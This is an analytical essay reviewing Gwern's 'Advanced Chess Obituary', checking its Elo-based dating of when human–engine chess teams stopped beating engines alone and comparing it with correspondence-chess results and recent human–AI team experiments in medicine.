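# Gwern's "Advanced Chess Obituary" and the decline of human–engine chess teams

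## What the essay argues

"Advanced Chess Obituary" is an essay about the rise and decline of chess teams that combine people with computers. Gwern Branwen wrote most of it around 2015 and added to it later, as part of *Miscellaneous*, a long page of notes on gwern.net. For some years, a human and a chess program playing together beat the program playing alone, and several well-known writers expected employment to follow the same pattern, with machines making people more valuable instead of redundant. Gwern argues that this stage was temporary in chess and that we should expect it to be temporary in other fields too.

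### Engines, ratings and the match in León

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. The engines of the 1990s did this mostly by brute calculation. They followed enormous numbers of possible sequences of moves, scored the final positions, and played the move with the best outcome the opponent could not prevent. Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, evaluated about 200 million possible moves a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

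A year later Kasparov tried playing with a computer instead of against one, in a format he called advanced chess. He recalled in a 2010 essay that he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov met in León, Spain, each with a PC running the chess software of his choice and a database of a few million games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with engines ended 3–3. He said this was because the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mix of humans and engines, and players began calling a team in which a human makes the final choice of move a centaur. The best centaurs, including two amateurs who won in 2005, seemed for a while to outplay both grandmasters and engines.

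Most of the essay's reasoning about dates runs on Elo ratings, the usual scale of chess strength. The difference between two ratings predicts a score:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of players A and B, and E_A is A's expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half a point. Equal ratings give an E_A of 0.5, a 100-point rating lead gives 0.64, and a 200-point lead gives 0.76. E_A depends only on the difference between the ratings, which are comparable only if they come from the same pool of games. A 3300 rating on one list may not represent the same strength as a 3300 on another.

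The formula can be used to test whether a human partner contributed anything, and Gwern applies it to a 2015 match. The grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an old version of the engine Rybka rated about 3050, played four games against Stockfish, rated 3290. Against Rybka alone, Stockfish should have scored 0.799 a game, or 3.2 points out of four. It scored 3.5, and Gwern concludes that Naroditsky apparently added nothing. The method is sound, but four games is a tiny sample. Taken literally, the result means that Naroditsky made Rybka about 100 points worse. If he had drawn one of the games he lost, the same calculation would have shown him making it 50 points better.

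The essay is half finished. Its argument takes up about ten paragraphs, followed by working material: tournament reports, interview excerpts, rough calculations, and four lines marked "TODO" for ratings that Gwern meant to look up. Some of the excerpts conflict. For example, one gives the score of Kasparov's unaided win over Topalov before León as 4–0, and another gives it as 5–1. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, dates the write-up to the end of 2015, but the calculations include an engine rating from 2016.

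### From Pascal's calculator to the end of the human computer

Gwern sorts a machine's progress at any task into four stages. At the subhuman stage, the machine does the task worse than people do. At the human stage, it beats many people. At the superhuman stage, it beats the best unaided human, but a human working with it can still improve on what it does alone. At the ultrahuman stage, human help no longer improves the result and can only make it worse.

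Gwern illustrates this with arithmetic. Pascal's calculator was ingenious but sold only a handful of units and changed very little. The human stage arrived with de Colmar's Arithmometer, a mechanical calculator that was limited but more reliable than the median clerk. (Gwern puts its sales in the millions without citing a source, and the figure should not be relied on.) Offices that bought calculators kept their clerks. Cheap, reliable arithmetic allowed small businesses to keep double-entry books and researchers to compile statistics, and this work needed people. The calculator was what economists call a complement, a technology that makes human work more valuable.

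In Gwern's account, "computer" remained an occupation long after machines surpassed people at arithmetic, because somebody still had to decide which sums to do, enter the numbers and carry results from one step to the next. The Manhattan Project employed human "computers", often women, who worked through procedures too complicated for any electromechanical calculator and checked that the answers were plausible. Accountants moved from balancing the books to more specialised work, such as international tax, but the occupation of "computer" disappeared once programmable digital computers could carry out the whole procedure as well as the arithmetic. The machine had become a substitute, a technology that replaces the work.

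The gains and losses fall on different people. Society benefits most at the last stage, when arithmetic is so plentiful that a phone can use it to animate a bouncing icon, but the worker benefits most at the earlier superhuman stage, when the machine multiplies what one person can do but still requires that person.

The arithmetic example differs from chess in how the machines displaced people. Human computers lost their jobs when machines took over the neighbouring task of putting the steps in order, since calculators were already nearly faultless at sums. A chess engine passes from the third stage to the fourth by getting better at the same task it has always done. Arithmetic therefore supports a somewhat weaker lesson, that a partnership lasts as long as there is some part of the job the machine can't do, which could be a short time or a very long one.

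Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an article on a wiki about advanced AI, also describes a point past which people cannot help. It calls an AI "efficient" if human advice does not improve its competence, and places chess around that level in 2016, with a note requesting a citation. The article draws two distinctions that Gwern's scheme lacks. First, an AI can be far stronger than any human without being efficient, if it still occasionally plays a move that a master can see is wrong. A centaur can therefore work even when the human is weaker than the engine, as long as the human can spot some of its mistakes. Second, an AI can be efficient without being optimal, or perfect. Checkers programs reached perfection in 2007, but chess engines could become impossible to help well before they reach it.

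### Dating the last transition

Gwern dates the subhuman stage of chess from 1951, when Alan Turing wrote the first chess program. It ended with one of two early programs, Mac Hack Six in 1967 or Chess 4.6 in 1977. Gwern takes the later date, which makes the stage 26 years long. The human stage then lasted 20 years, until Deep Blue's victory in 1997. Gwern uses these two lengths, along with several calculations later in the essay, to make five estimates of when humans stopped being useful.

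| Basis | Calculation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The next stage is as long as the average of the first two | 1997 + 23 | 2020 |
| Each stage is six years shorter than the one before | 1997 + 14 | 2011 |
| Engines reach the rating of perfect play | 2016 + (3600 − 3358) / 50 | about 2021 |
| Trend lines for engines and centaurs cross | 2963 + 38x = 3128 + 8.6x, with x in years after 2008 | 2013.6 |
| The centaurs' lead shrinks from 165 points in 2008 to 52 in 2014 | 2014 + 52 / 18 | 2016.8 |

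The third row is an upper bound. If perfect play is rated about 3600, the engine Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016, and engines gain 50 points a year, then a human partner would have nothing left to improve within about five years. Gwern adds that 32 times the computing power might have closed the gap already in 2016, and that anyone could rent a 128-processor machine from Amazon for $12 an hour.

The five methods all give dates between 2011 and 2021, but most of this agreement disappears when the inputs change slightly. The average in the first row does not depend on where the boundary between the two stages falls, because together they run from 1951 to 1997 and so always average 23 years. The trend in the second row depends entirely on that boundary. If Mac Hack Six is the dividing line, the stages last 16 and 30 years, so they are getting longer, and the same reasoning puts the end of the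 centaur in 2041. Any two lengths fit a trend, so a third is needed to test it.

Other ways of dividing the history give stages of different lengths. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts about 49 years from beginner to superhuman level and 11 more to the best performance at the time of writing. Gwern notes that Go programs took about thirty years to beat weak amateurs and another decade to beat strong amateurs and low-ranked professionals. They then went from beating a strong professional to winning 60 straight games against the world's best players in about a year. The pace depended on when new methods arrived, and nothing suggests that stages have a natural length.

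The ceiling is even less certain. Ken Regan, a computer scientist known for his work on detecting cheats, put it at 3500 or 3600 and acknowledged in *Truth From Zero* (2017) that many others consider this low. He bases it partly on a line relating players' ratings to the errors in their moves, which he extends to zero error. He also assumes that a slightly randomised version of a top engine would score at least 10 to 15% against any opponent. By the Elo formula, such a score means a deficit of roughly 300 to 380 points. Regan adds this to the ratings of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where the best engines then stood near 3226, to get his ceiling. The same engines stood above 3400 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), where the same assumption would give a ceiling of at least 3700.

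Gwern's rating of 3358 for Komodo seems to come from the scale with higher numbers, since the TCEC list had Komodo at 3224 as late as December 2017. Gwern therefore seems to subtract a rating on one scale from a ceiling on another. Taking both figures from Regan's preferred scale widens the gap from 242 points to 376 and moves the date to 2025. The yearly gain is just as uncertain. Gwern's own calculations include rates of 13, 38, 50 and 67 points a year, so closing the original 242-point gap could take anywhere from under four years to nearly nineteen.

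More recent ratings cannot settle whether engines have passed the ceiling. Banks, in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (18th July)*, listed Stockfish 18 at 3827 in 2026, and CCRL (2026) rated the same engine 4103 on another of its lists. Both lists cover variants in which the pieces start on shuffled squares. The 276-point gap suggests that the absolute number means little.

The last two rows rightly compare centaurs with engines directly, but they too have faults. The 2013 crossing assumes that engines gain 38 points a year, a figure that again depends on Komodo's 3358 rating. With the 13 points a year that Gwern gets from ratings based on move quality, the crossing moves to around 2045. The 52-point lead in the last row is miscalculated. Centaurs scored 54% against engines in a 2014 tournament, which is a lead of about 27 points by the Elo formula, but Gwern's calculation divides the engine's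 rating by the number of games along with everything else. Correcting this brings the crossing forward to 2015.

Engines were improving quickly and human–engine teams more slowly, so it was reasonable to bet that engines alone would overtake the teams some time in the two decades after 2005. The calculations are not enough to predict the year, and only game results can show that engines did overtake the teams.

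### The human who copies the engine

One objection is that a human–engine team should never do worse than the engine alone, because the human can always play the move the engine recommends. A reader raised this with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in the comments on Aaronson's *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)*, after Aaronson remarked that pure AI already beats any attempt to improve on it in chess. Aaronson conceded that copying the engine would do equally well. Gwern disagreed in the next comment, saying that teams had lost games because somebody misclicked while copying the move.

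Even a small rate of human error matters when the human's benefit is also small. In an example with invented numbers, a human overrides the engine's first choice on 5% of moves. Seventy per cent of these overrides are right and gain 0.2 pawns each; the rest are wrong and lose 0.3. An average override is then worth 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.05 pawns, so the human adds 0.0025 pawns per move across all moves. One misclick every 2,000 moves, or every 40 games of 50 moves, cancels this gain if it loses five pawns. Counting in pawns also overstates the human's value, because losing five pawns at once usually loses the game, while gaining a fifth of a pawn often changes nothing.

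The same numbers show how a human partner can become useless without getting any worse at chess. If the engine improves until a correct override gains only 0.13 pawns, the human's overrides barely break even. Below that, they harm the team even if the human plays as well as before. A better interface could eliminate misclicks, and a human who never overrides the engine would then add exactly nothing. The objection would hold in that case, but the team would still have no reason to include the human.

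Other readers thought that people still had something to add. Joseph Conlon pointed out that Stockfish and Leela, an open-source engine built on different principles, sometimes disagree sharply about a position, and that a human can reasonably trust Stockfish when the position is open and tactical and Leela when it is closed and strategic. Aaronson found this very interesting and asked whether a program could learn to make the same choice. Once people can describe a skill like this, somebody can try to automate it.

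### Jobs, and a sharper version of the claim

Economists have a different objection. They accept that machines may come to do every task better than people, but argue that people would still have work to do because of comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up least. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or inspect 10 houses, and a person can write one report or inspect one house. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for every house it inspects, while the person gives up only one. Total output is therefore highest if the person inspects houses.

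The economist Daniel Susskind accepts the principle but doubts that it is reassuring. He uses the term "task encroachment" for the gradual, unpredictable but relentless spread of machines into work that people used to do. He argues that some tasks may always remain for people, but the theory does not guarantee that there will be enough of them or that they will pay a living wage. In some of his models, wages fall to zero as workers crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. In the house inspector example, nobody will pay more for an hour of the inspector's work than for the six minutes a machine takes to do the same job, so the inspector's wage has to fall as machine time gets cheaper.

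Comparative advantage is not a reason to keep the human in a centaur team. It applies when machine time is scarce and a person who takes one task frees the machine for another. In chess there is only one move to choose at a time, so the human doesn't free the engine for other work and can only make the move better or worse. The objection is stronger against the essay's remarks on employment, but Gwern says only that an ultrahuman machine abolishes an occupation. He expects people to move to more skilled work, though those who are old or unexceptional may have trouble. Chess players kept their occupation because, as Susskind observes, the public cared whether a human was playing.

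By 2018 gwern's tone had hardened. DeepMind had published a fuller account of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess from the rules and beat Stockfish, and Kasparov had written an accompanying editorial urging humans and machines to combine their strengths. Gwern's *AlphaZero*, posted on Reddit, accused Kasparov of rescuing an old claim by changing its meaning. Gwern argued that partnership had once meant the engine suggested tactics and the player routinely overrode them for strategic reasons, but now meant learning from the machine and handling whatever it did not. Gwern also called Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen, whose book *Average Is Over* (2013) presented freestyle chess as a model for much of the economy, "very irresponsible" for encouraging complacency when it should have been obvious that engines would keep improving until the human was a net liability. Gwern wrote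 that the centaur era had lasted "barely a decade" in chess and a year at best in Go.

Some of this is unfair to Cowen. Gwern's own excerpts from the book include a report that the top freestyle players feared the next generation of programs would match or beat them, and a warning that a human below a certain skill level makes the team worse. "Barely a decade" is also hard to reconcile with the essay's crossing dates of 2013 and 2016, which are 15 and 18 years after the León match.

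*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), a repost of Gwern's comment on the forum LessWrong, attributes a still stronger claim to Gwern in its title, which says that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years. The comment itself gives a decade only for chess and sets no general limit. When a reader there objected that one cannot generalise from games with fixed options and full information to the whole range of human endeavour, Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should not have done so either, back when they liked the result. This is a good reply to Cowen and Kasparov, but it does not answer the reader's objection. If the objection is right, neither side can use chess as evidence about other fields.

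## Chess results with and without a human partner

A fair test of whether a human partner helps would pit a human–engine team against the same engine playing alone, on the same hardware, over hundreds of games. None of the famous events fully met these conditions. Some had humans on both sides, some lasted four games, and in others one side had the better computer.

### From León to the freestyle tournaments

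The León match of 1998 belongs to the first group. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without engines, but they drew 3–3 with them, so the engines narrowed the gap between the two men. No engine played alone, so we don't know whether either man improved on his software. In a second León match in 1999, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1, with both using the engine Hiarcs 7.32. The chess journalist Frederic Friedel, whom Gwern quotes, attributed this to Karpov's inexperience with computers, though Anand was also the higher-rated player by then.

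Engines playing alone entered the 2005 freestyle tournament on the website Playchess and did badly. Kasparov wrote that masters and grandmasters using relatively weak machines knocked out even the strongest computers. Three of the four semi-finalists were grandmasters with engines. The fourth was ZackS, a team of two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton (rated 1685) and Zackary Stephen (rated 1398). In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a partner rated above 2600. According to Clive Thompson's book *Smarter Than You Think*, which Gwern excerpts, they also beat a version of the chess supercomputer Hydra. A few days later, Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten grandmasters, 5.5–0.5.

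Cramton and Stephen ran five chess programs on three computers and checked whether the programs agreed on a move. They also searched databases for earlier games with similar positions and kept to two openings, the Grünfeld and the Najdorf, in which statistics and engine analysis could guide them. Sometimes, to rattle the opponent, they played a move that the engines ranked low. The grandmasters understood chess far better, but an engine could supply much of that understanding to anybody. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to analyze longer and which program to believe, which an engine could not do for them.

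ZackS won only one tournament and had the advantage of three computers, but other weak players also did well. Anson Williams, a London software developer who put his own strength at 1700 or 1800, had a run of four freestyle events in which his team won 23 games, drew 27 and lost one. That record corresponds to a lead of about 160 Elo points over the other teams. Gwern subtracts an amateur's rating from a grandmaster's and infers from the 2005 final that the best teams had a "human-part" advantage of more than 1,050 points. This inference fails because, once both sides have engines, a thousand points of unaided chess skill may be worth very little, and a small edge in handling the engines can outweigh them.

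Dagh Nielsen, a leading freestyle player, estimated that human–engine teams were at least 300 Elo points stronger than an engine alone, while Nelson Hernandez, who prepared openings for Williams, estimated 100 to 150. These figures are better read as a disagreement between two experts than as a decline over time. Gwern dates Nielsen's estimate to about 2010 and Hernandez's to 2013, but the essay also excerpts a 2007 group interview in which Hernandez already gives 100 to 150. Other interviewees' predictions of a top team's score against an engine ranged from 53% to 80%, which is a lead of 21 to 241 points. Hernandez added that a mediocre team might have no advantage.

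The same players described the engine faults that a human partner was there to correct. Engines wasted time on forced moves, fell into known opening traps, and took risks to win when a draw was enough to qualify. One player mentioned rook endings in which the engine pushed a pawn to the seventh rank and drew, when leaving it on the sixth and bringing up the king would have won. A programmer can fix nearly all of these faults.

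### Centaurs against engines in 2014 and 2015

The best head-to-head figures come from the Freestyle Battle of 2014, a tournament on the website InfinityChess. Before each round, its 30 entrants chose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically. After 18 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13. That score of 53.5 to 42.5 corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points. If the games are treated as independent, the 95% range is roughly zero to 84 points, so the lead was probably real but could have been negligible.

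Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White. They scored 65% with White and only 44% with Black, and they had White in 54 of the 96 games. An even split of colours would have cut their lead to about 31 points. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who wrote about the event, concluded that centaurs gained mainly by exploiting an advantage from the opening, and that their superiority almost vanished without one. The engines also played from opening books that their owners had prepared, so the tournament measured what a human adds during the game beyond that preparation.

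Later in the event the score stood at 82 to 70. The miscalculated 52-point lead in Gwern's dating estimates comes from this sum, in which 3247 is an estimate of Stockfish's rating:

(3247 + 400 × (82 − 70)) / (82 + 70) = 52.9

This is a garbled form of a rule of thumb for estimating how strongly somebody played: take the opponents' rating and add 400 times the margin of victory divided by the number of games. Dividing the rating as well adds 21 meaningless points. With the brackets in the right place, the sum is

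3247 + 400 × (82 − 70) / (82 + 70) = 3279

and the lead is 32 points. The rule of thumb is itself slightly generous, and the standard Elo formula gives

400 × log10(82 / 70) = 27

The error made Gwern's case look weaker than it was. The centaurs' lead in 2014 was about half what the essay reports, so the human partner was closer to useless than the essay suggests.

Centaurs kept some of their lead in 2015. In the seventh of InfinityChess's monthly weekend tournaments that year, ten centaurs and twenty engines played seven games each. Each group won eight games, so Gwern estimates that being a centaur roughly doubled the chance of winning a game, from 4.3% to 8.7%. The centaurs averaged 3.75 points and the engines 3.375, a difference of about 37 Elo points, close to the 2014 figure. These were small events, but their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that engines had already overtaken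 centaurs by 2013.

Two matches from the same period, by contrast, gave no sign of a human contribution. One was Naroditsky's in 2015. In the other, in 2014, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, with a 2008 laptop running Rybka, lost 3–1 to a Stockfish that had no opening book or endgame tables. Rybka was about 200 rating points weaker, so it should have scored 0.96 out of four on its own, and with Nakamura it scored one. A decade earlier, strong players with weak machines had beaten the best engines, but by 2015 they could not. However, eight games are too few to reveal a contribution of 30 or even 100 rating points, and neither grandmaster was a practised centaur. Nakamura had tried freestyle chess before without much success, and Cowen thought this was because he did not trust the machines enough.

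The Internet Chess Club's championship of October 2015 was even less informative, because 25 of the 28 games in the final were draws. A human with engines came first, with one win and six draws, and another came last. Two more human–engine teams and about four engines finished in between, though Gwern had to guess which were which from their profile pages. The winner, Alvin Alcala, had built a huge database of human, engine and freestyle games and turned it into trees of opening analysis. Hardware could also matter more than the human. Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich, suggested in 2009 that Rybka running on a cluster might be slightly better than any other freestyle team.

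### Grading the moves

A game produces only one result, so Ken Regan graded individual moves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used Stockfish 4, searching to a depth of 19 half-moves, to judge games from freestyle, computer and correspondence events. This gave him 4,374 data points, each covering at least 100 moves. He mainly compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines playing alone, all from 2005 to 2008. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have taken about half of the top 100 places.

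In Regan's ranking by move matching, the percentage of moves that were also Stockfish's first choice, freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places. They took slightly less than half in his rankings based on average error, which is how much advantage, measured in pawns, the moves gave away by Stockfish's evaluation.

The measures can disagree because move matching counts every departure from Stockfish's top move equally, while average error weights each one by its size. A move rated a hundredth of a pawn below the top move counts as one miss, and so does a three-pawn blunder, but the blunder adds 300 times as much error. A team that usually finds the top move but occasionally blunders will therefore do well on move matching and poorly on average error.

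Regan gives a more specific reason. About half of the engine performances came from CEGT, a group that runs long matches between engines, and these had much lower errors than the other computer events. CEGT's engines had two hours for their first 40 moves. The freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus 15 to 30 seconds per move, or 70 to 110 minutes for 40 moves, so thinking time may explain part of the difference.

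Move matching probably overstates the teams' strength somewhat. Players who compare several engines tend to choose moves on which the engines agree, and another engine is likely to agree too. On the other hand, if a human found a better move than Stockfish's, both kinds of measure would count it as a mistake. Regan removed one bias by evaluating the games with Stockfish 4, which did not exist when they were played. His earlier study had used Rybka 3, and many of the teams had played with older versions of Rybka.

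In a 2014 follow-up that Gwern excerpts, Regan converted move quality into Elo ratings. The freestyle teams of 2005 to 2008 rated 3106, and the CEGT engines of 2007 and 2008 rated 2985. The 121-point difference is within the range Hernandez had guessed. By 2013 the engines in TCEC, the engine championship, had reached 3083, nearly level with the human–engine teams of five years earlier. Together with the results from 2014 and 2015, these ratings form a fairly consistent picture in which a good human partner was worth about 120 points in the late 2000s and about 30 by the middle of the next decade.

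### Correspondence chess after AlphaZero

Gwern's record of direct contests between centaurs and engines stops in 2015. Correspondence chess extends the evidence to the present, because the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) permits engines and gives players days to consider each move. Before 2015, engines evaluated positions with formulas that programmers had written and tuned, whereas AlphaZero later used a neural network that it had trained by playing against itself. Leela adopted the same approach, and Stockfish added a neural network to its fast search in 2020.

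Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, says he could win by research before neural-network engines arrived. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives an example. The standard book on the opening recommended castling on move 21, and engines of the time rated the move highly because it kept an extra pawn, but it led to an ending that the opponent could block completely. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different ending, which he won. When he later checked his favourite old games with neural-network engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. He thinks the main hope left for humans may be to build on small advantages by manoeuvring slowly in positions where the pawns are locked.

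Edwards tried this in the world final against Sergey Osipov. He spent nearly forty moves inducing Osipov to advance one pawn by one square, while avoiding the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. In remarks reposted in the forum thread *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, he said that no computer would consider or find the sequence. The game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

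Other leading players also believe that they contribute. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) acknowledged owning very powerful machines but denied that they explained his title, because his new ideas were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". In 2015 the Turkish grandmaster Tansel Turgut said that a human used to add 200 to 300 rating points and now added less, but that a centaur would still score 70 to 80% against an engine alone (quoted on the blog that carried *The Draw Problem in Advanced Chess*, 2017). That would be a lead of about 150 to 240 points, far more than centaurs managed in the faster games of 2014. However, players rarely see how the same game would have gone without them. Edwards's long manoeuvre may have been beyond any engine, but an engine might still have drawn the game.

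Wins have almost disappeared from top-level correspondence chess. Marjan Šemrl won six games to take the title in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*. Aleksandr Dronov took the title in both the *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament* and ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* with only three wins in each.

| Final | Years | Champion's record |
|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009–2011 | 6 wins, 10 draws |
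| 27th | 2011–2014 | 3 wins, 13 draws |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 3 wins, 13 draws |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 2 wins, 14 draws |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 1 win, 15 draws (ten players shared the title) |
| 34th | 2024– | unfinished; only draws by August 2026 |

Even the last few wins in the table had little to do with the chess played. One of Edwards's two wins came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other came against a player who forfeited nearly all his games. The remaining 120 games of that final produced one ordinary win, as The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) pointed out. The 33rd final had no ordinary wins. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, counted 126 draws and ten wins, all due to Dronov's death during the event. Turgut was one of the ten players who shared the title. In the 34th final, 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, and all of them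 were draws, according to Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. Together, the two finals had about 180 completed games with no wins from play.

### What a draw can hide

Gwern infers from the draws in correspondence chess that humans no longer add anything, or that their good and bad contributions cancel out. But the results would look much the same if humans were still improving the moves, because a player can make several slightly inferior moves and still draw. A partner who replaces some of those moves with better ones may never change a result. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a forum thread opened by Uski (2023), the chess programmer Uri Blass guessed that all the players checked their moves with Stockfish, and that they could draw in different ways with moves that Stockfish would not suggest but would not rate as mistakes.

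Frequent draws leave little room for a human partner to improve an engine's results in correspondence chess. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) put the share of draws at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments. If centaurs played engines under those conditions and won every decisive game, they would score 51%, a lead of seven points under the Elo formula. A human who greatly improved the quality of play would therefore be at most seven points ahead of one who did nothing, and it would take thousands of games to tell them apart reliably. The finals do not offer that comparison, because every entrant is a person who may use an engine. If they all contribute equally, none gains an advantage over the others, just as if they all copied Stockfish.

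In one sense this does not affect Gwern's argument, because the essay defines the ultrahuman stage by results, and a human who improves the moves but not the score is no use to a team that wants to win. But if humans can still improve the moves, the partnership ended partly because of chess itself, where better moves no longer led to better results. In work without that limit, the same small improvement might still be worth paying for.

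Organisers are trying to make small differences between players show up in results again. Nickel's 78-game test tournament, which began in November 2025, uses a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar in which a player who finishes a drawn game with more material gets three points and the opponent gets one. ICCF lists another test, which began in September 2025 with help from TCEC, in which 14 players rated above 2500 start from deliberately unbalanced openings. TCEC already uses such openings to separate engines that would otherwise draw nearly every game. Both tests match correspondence players against one another, but measuring what the human adds would also require some engines playing alone.

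## Experiments on human–AI teams in other fields

A reader of avturchin's repost doubted that we could learn much from chess about other kinds of work, because chess has a fixed list of legal moves, both players see the whole position, and nobody disputes the result. Gwern's reply about Cowen and Kasparov did not resolve that doubt. Researchers have now paired people with AI systems on many other tasks and measured the results.

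The reader's objection still matters for interpreting these experiments. A doctor in a clinic can examine a patient whom the AI knows only from a written description, and this extra information could keep the doctor useful long after the AI reasons better. Most medical experiments remove this advantage by giving the doctor and the AI the same written case, which makes the task more like chess. Such experiments can show whether people improve an AI's judgement, but they don't measure what people contribute by knowing things the AI doesn't.

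### Three scores for the same task

Testing Gwern's argument requires scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for a team that beats the person alone and "human–AI synergy" for a team that beats both the person and the AI. Only synergy shows that the human adds something, because people can achieve augmentation by simply copying a better machine's answers.

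Many productivity studies compare workers who have an AI tool with workers who don't, so they can detect only augmentation. This comparison makes sense where law or safety rules out full automation, but it cannot distinguish Gwern's superhuman stage from the ultrahuman one. Other studies test humans and AI separately but not as a team. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports one in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, against 15.9% for 20 physicians on a subset of them. That comparison doesn't show whether a physician could have improved o3's answers.

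Vaccaro and her colleagues searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that met their criteria, which included reporting all three scores. These papers covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and supplied 370 separate comparisons. MIT Sloan (2024) announced the results when *Nature Human Behaviour* published them that October. To combine scores from different tasks, the meta-analysis used Hedges' g, which, apart from a small-sample correction, is

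g = (team's average − comparison average) / standard deviation

On average, human–AI teams outperformed people working alone, with a medium-to-large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone, by an effect size of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The average combines gains and losses. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the people alone. Where the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 relative to the AI alone. An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both results with the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI systems that were 73% accurate. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. They classified birds with 81% accuracy on their own and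 90% with the AI, which was more accurate than either alone. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

This resembles Gwern's sequence of stages, except that human partners became a burden much sooner than in chess. Centaurs still had a small lead in 2014, 17 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, whereas the average participant in these experiments was already a burden once the AI was ahead. The choice of people probably accounts for much of the difference, because the experiments often used students or online workers with little experience of the system, while the best freestyle players were specialists. The AI would be ultrahuman only if nobody could improve its results, and the average participant's failure to do so does not show that.

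The type of task also mattered. Teams scored 0.27 below the better partner when choosing among set options, and 0.19 above it when creating something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48, from only 34 comparisons). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying an idea and the AI filling in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers.

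Centaur teams use the same arrangement, and people had the final say in over 95% of the systems studied. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so this could easily be chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference to whether the team beat the better partner.

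### Medical trials with language models

Most of those experiments came before today's language models, which doctors can question in ordinary English. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* gives the difference a 95% confidence interval of −4 to 8 points, so GPT-4 may have helped a little or not at all. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

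One explanation was that the physicians did not know how to use the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) therefore built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the clinician's, listed where the two disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. They tested it on 70 clinicians, with the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial. Clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own answers before seeing the AI's analysis and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either team's average.

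A better interface thus brought the teams close to the AI's own score, but not past it. It also created a new problem, because the model sometimes repeated the clinicians' diagnoses, which made its second opinion less useful. When clinicians answered first, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the model went first.

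In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues used a stronger model and harder questions. In April 2026 they gave 101 generalist physicians six cases each, based on real requests for a specialist's advice. The physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but still scored below leading models working alone. The physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Those who consulted it averaged only 1.8 messages per case.

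The trial also has some of the better evidence that the physicians had something to add. Adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have beaten both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. However, GPT-5.4 might have done better with fuller instructions than the physicians gave it in those short exchanges, so this does not show that the combination would beat the best AI working alone.

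A human reviewer also has to do better than a second AI would. Wu and colleagues found that having one company's model review another's answer worked better than having a model review its own, by 2.6 percentage points on average. The amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle tournament gained an advantage by comparing several engines, a task that software did in this study.

### When to believe the machine

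In a dermatology study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

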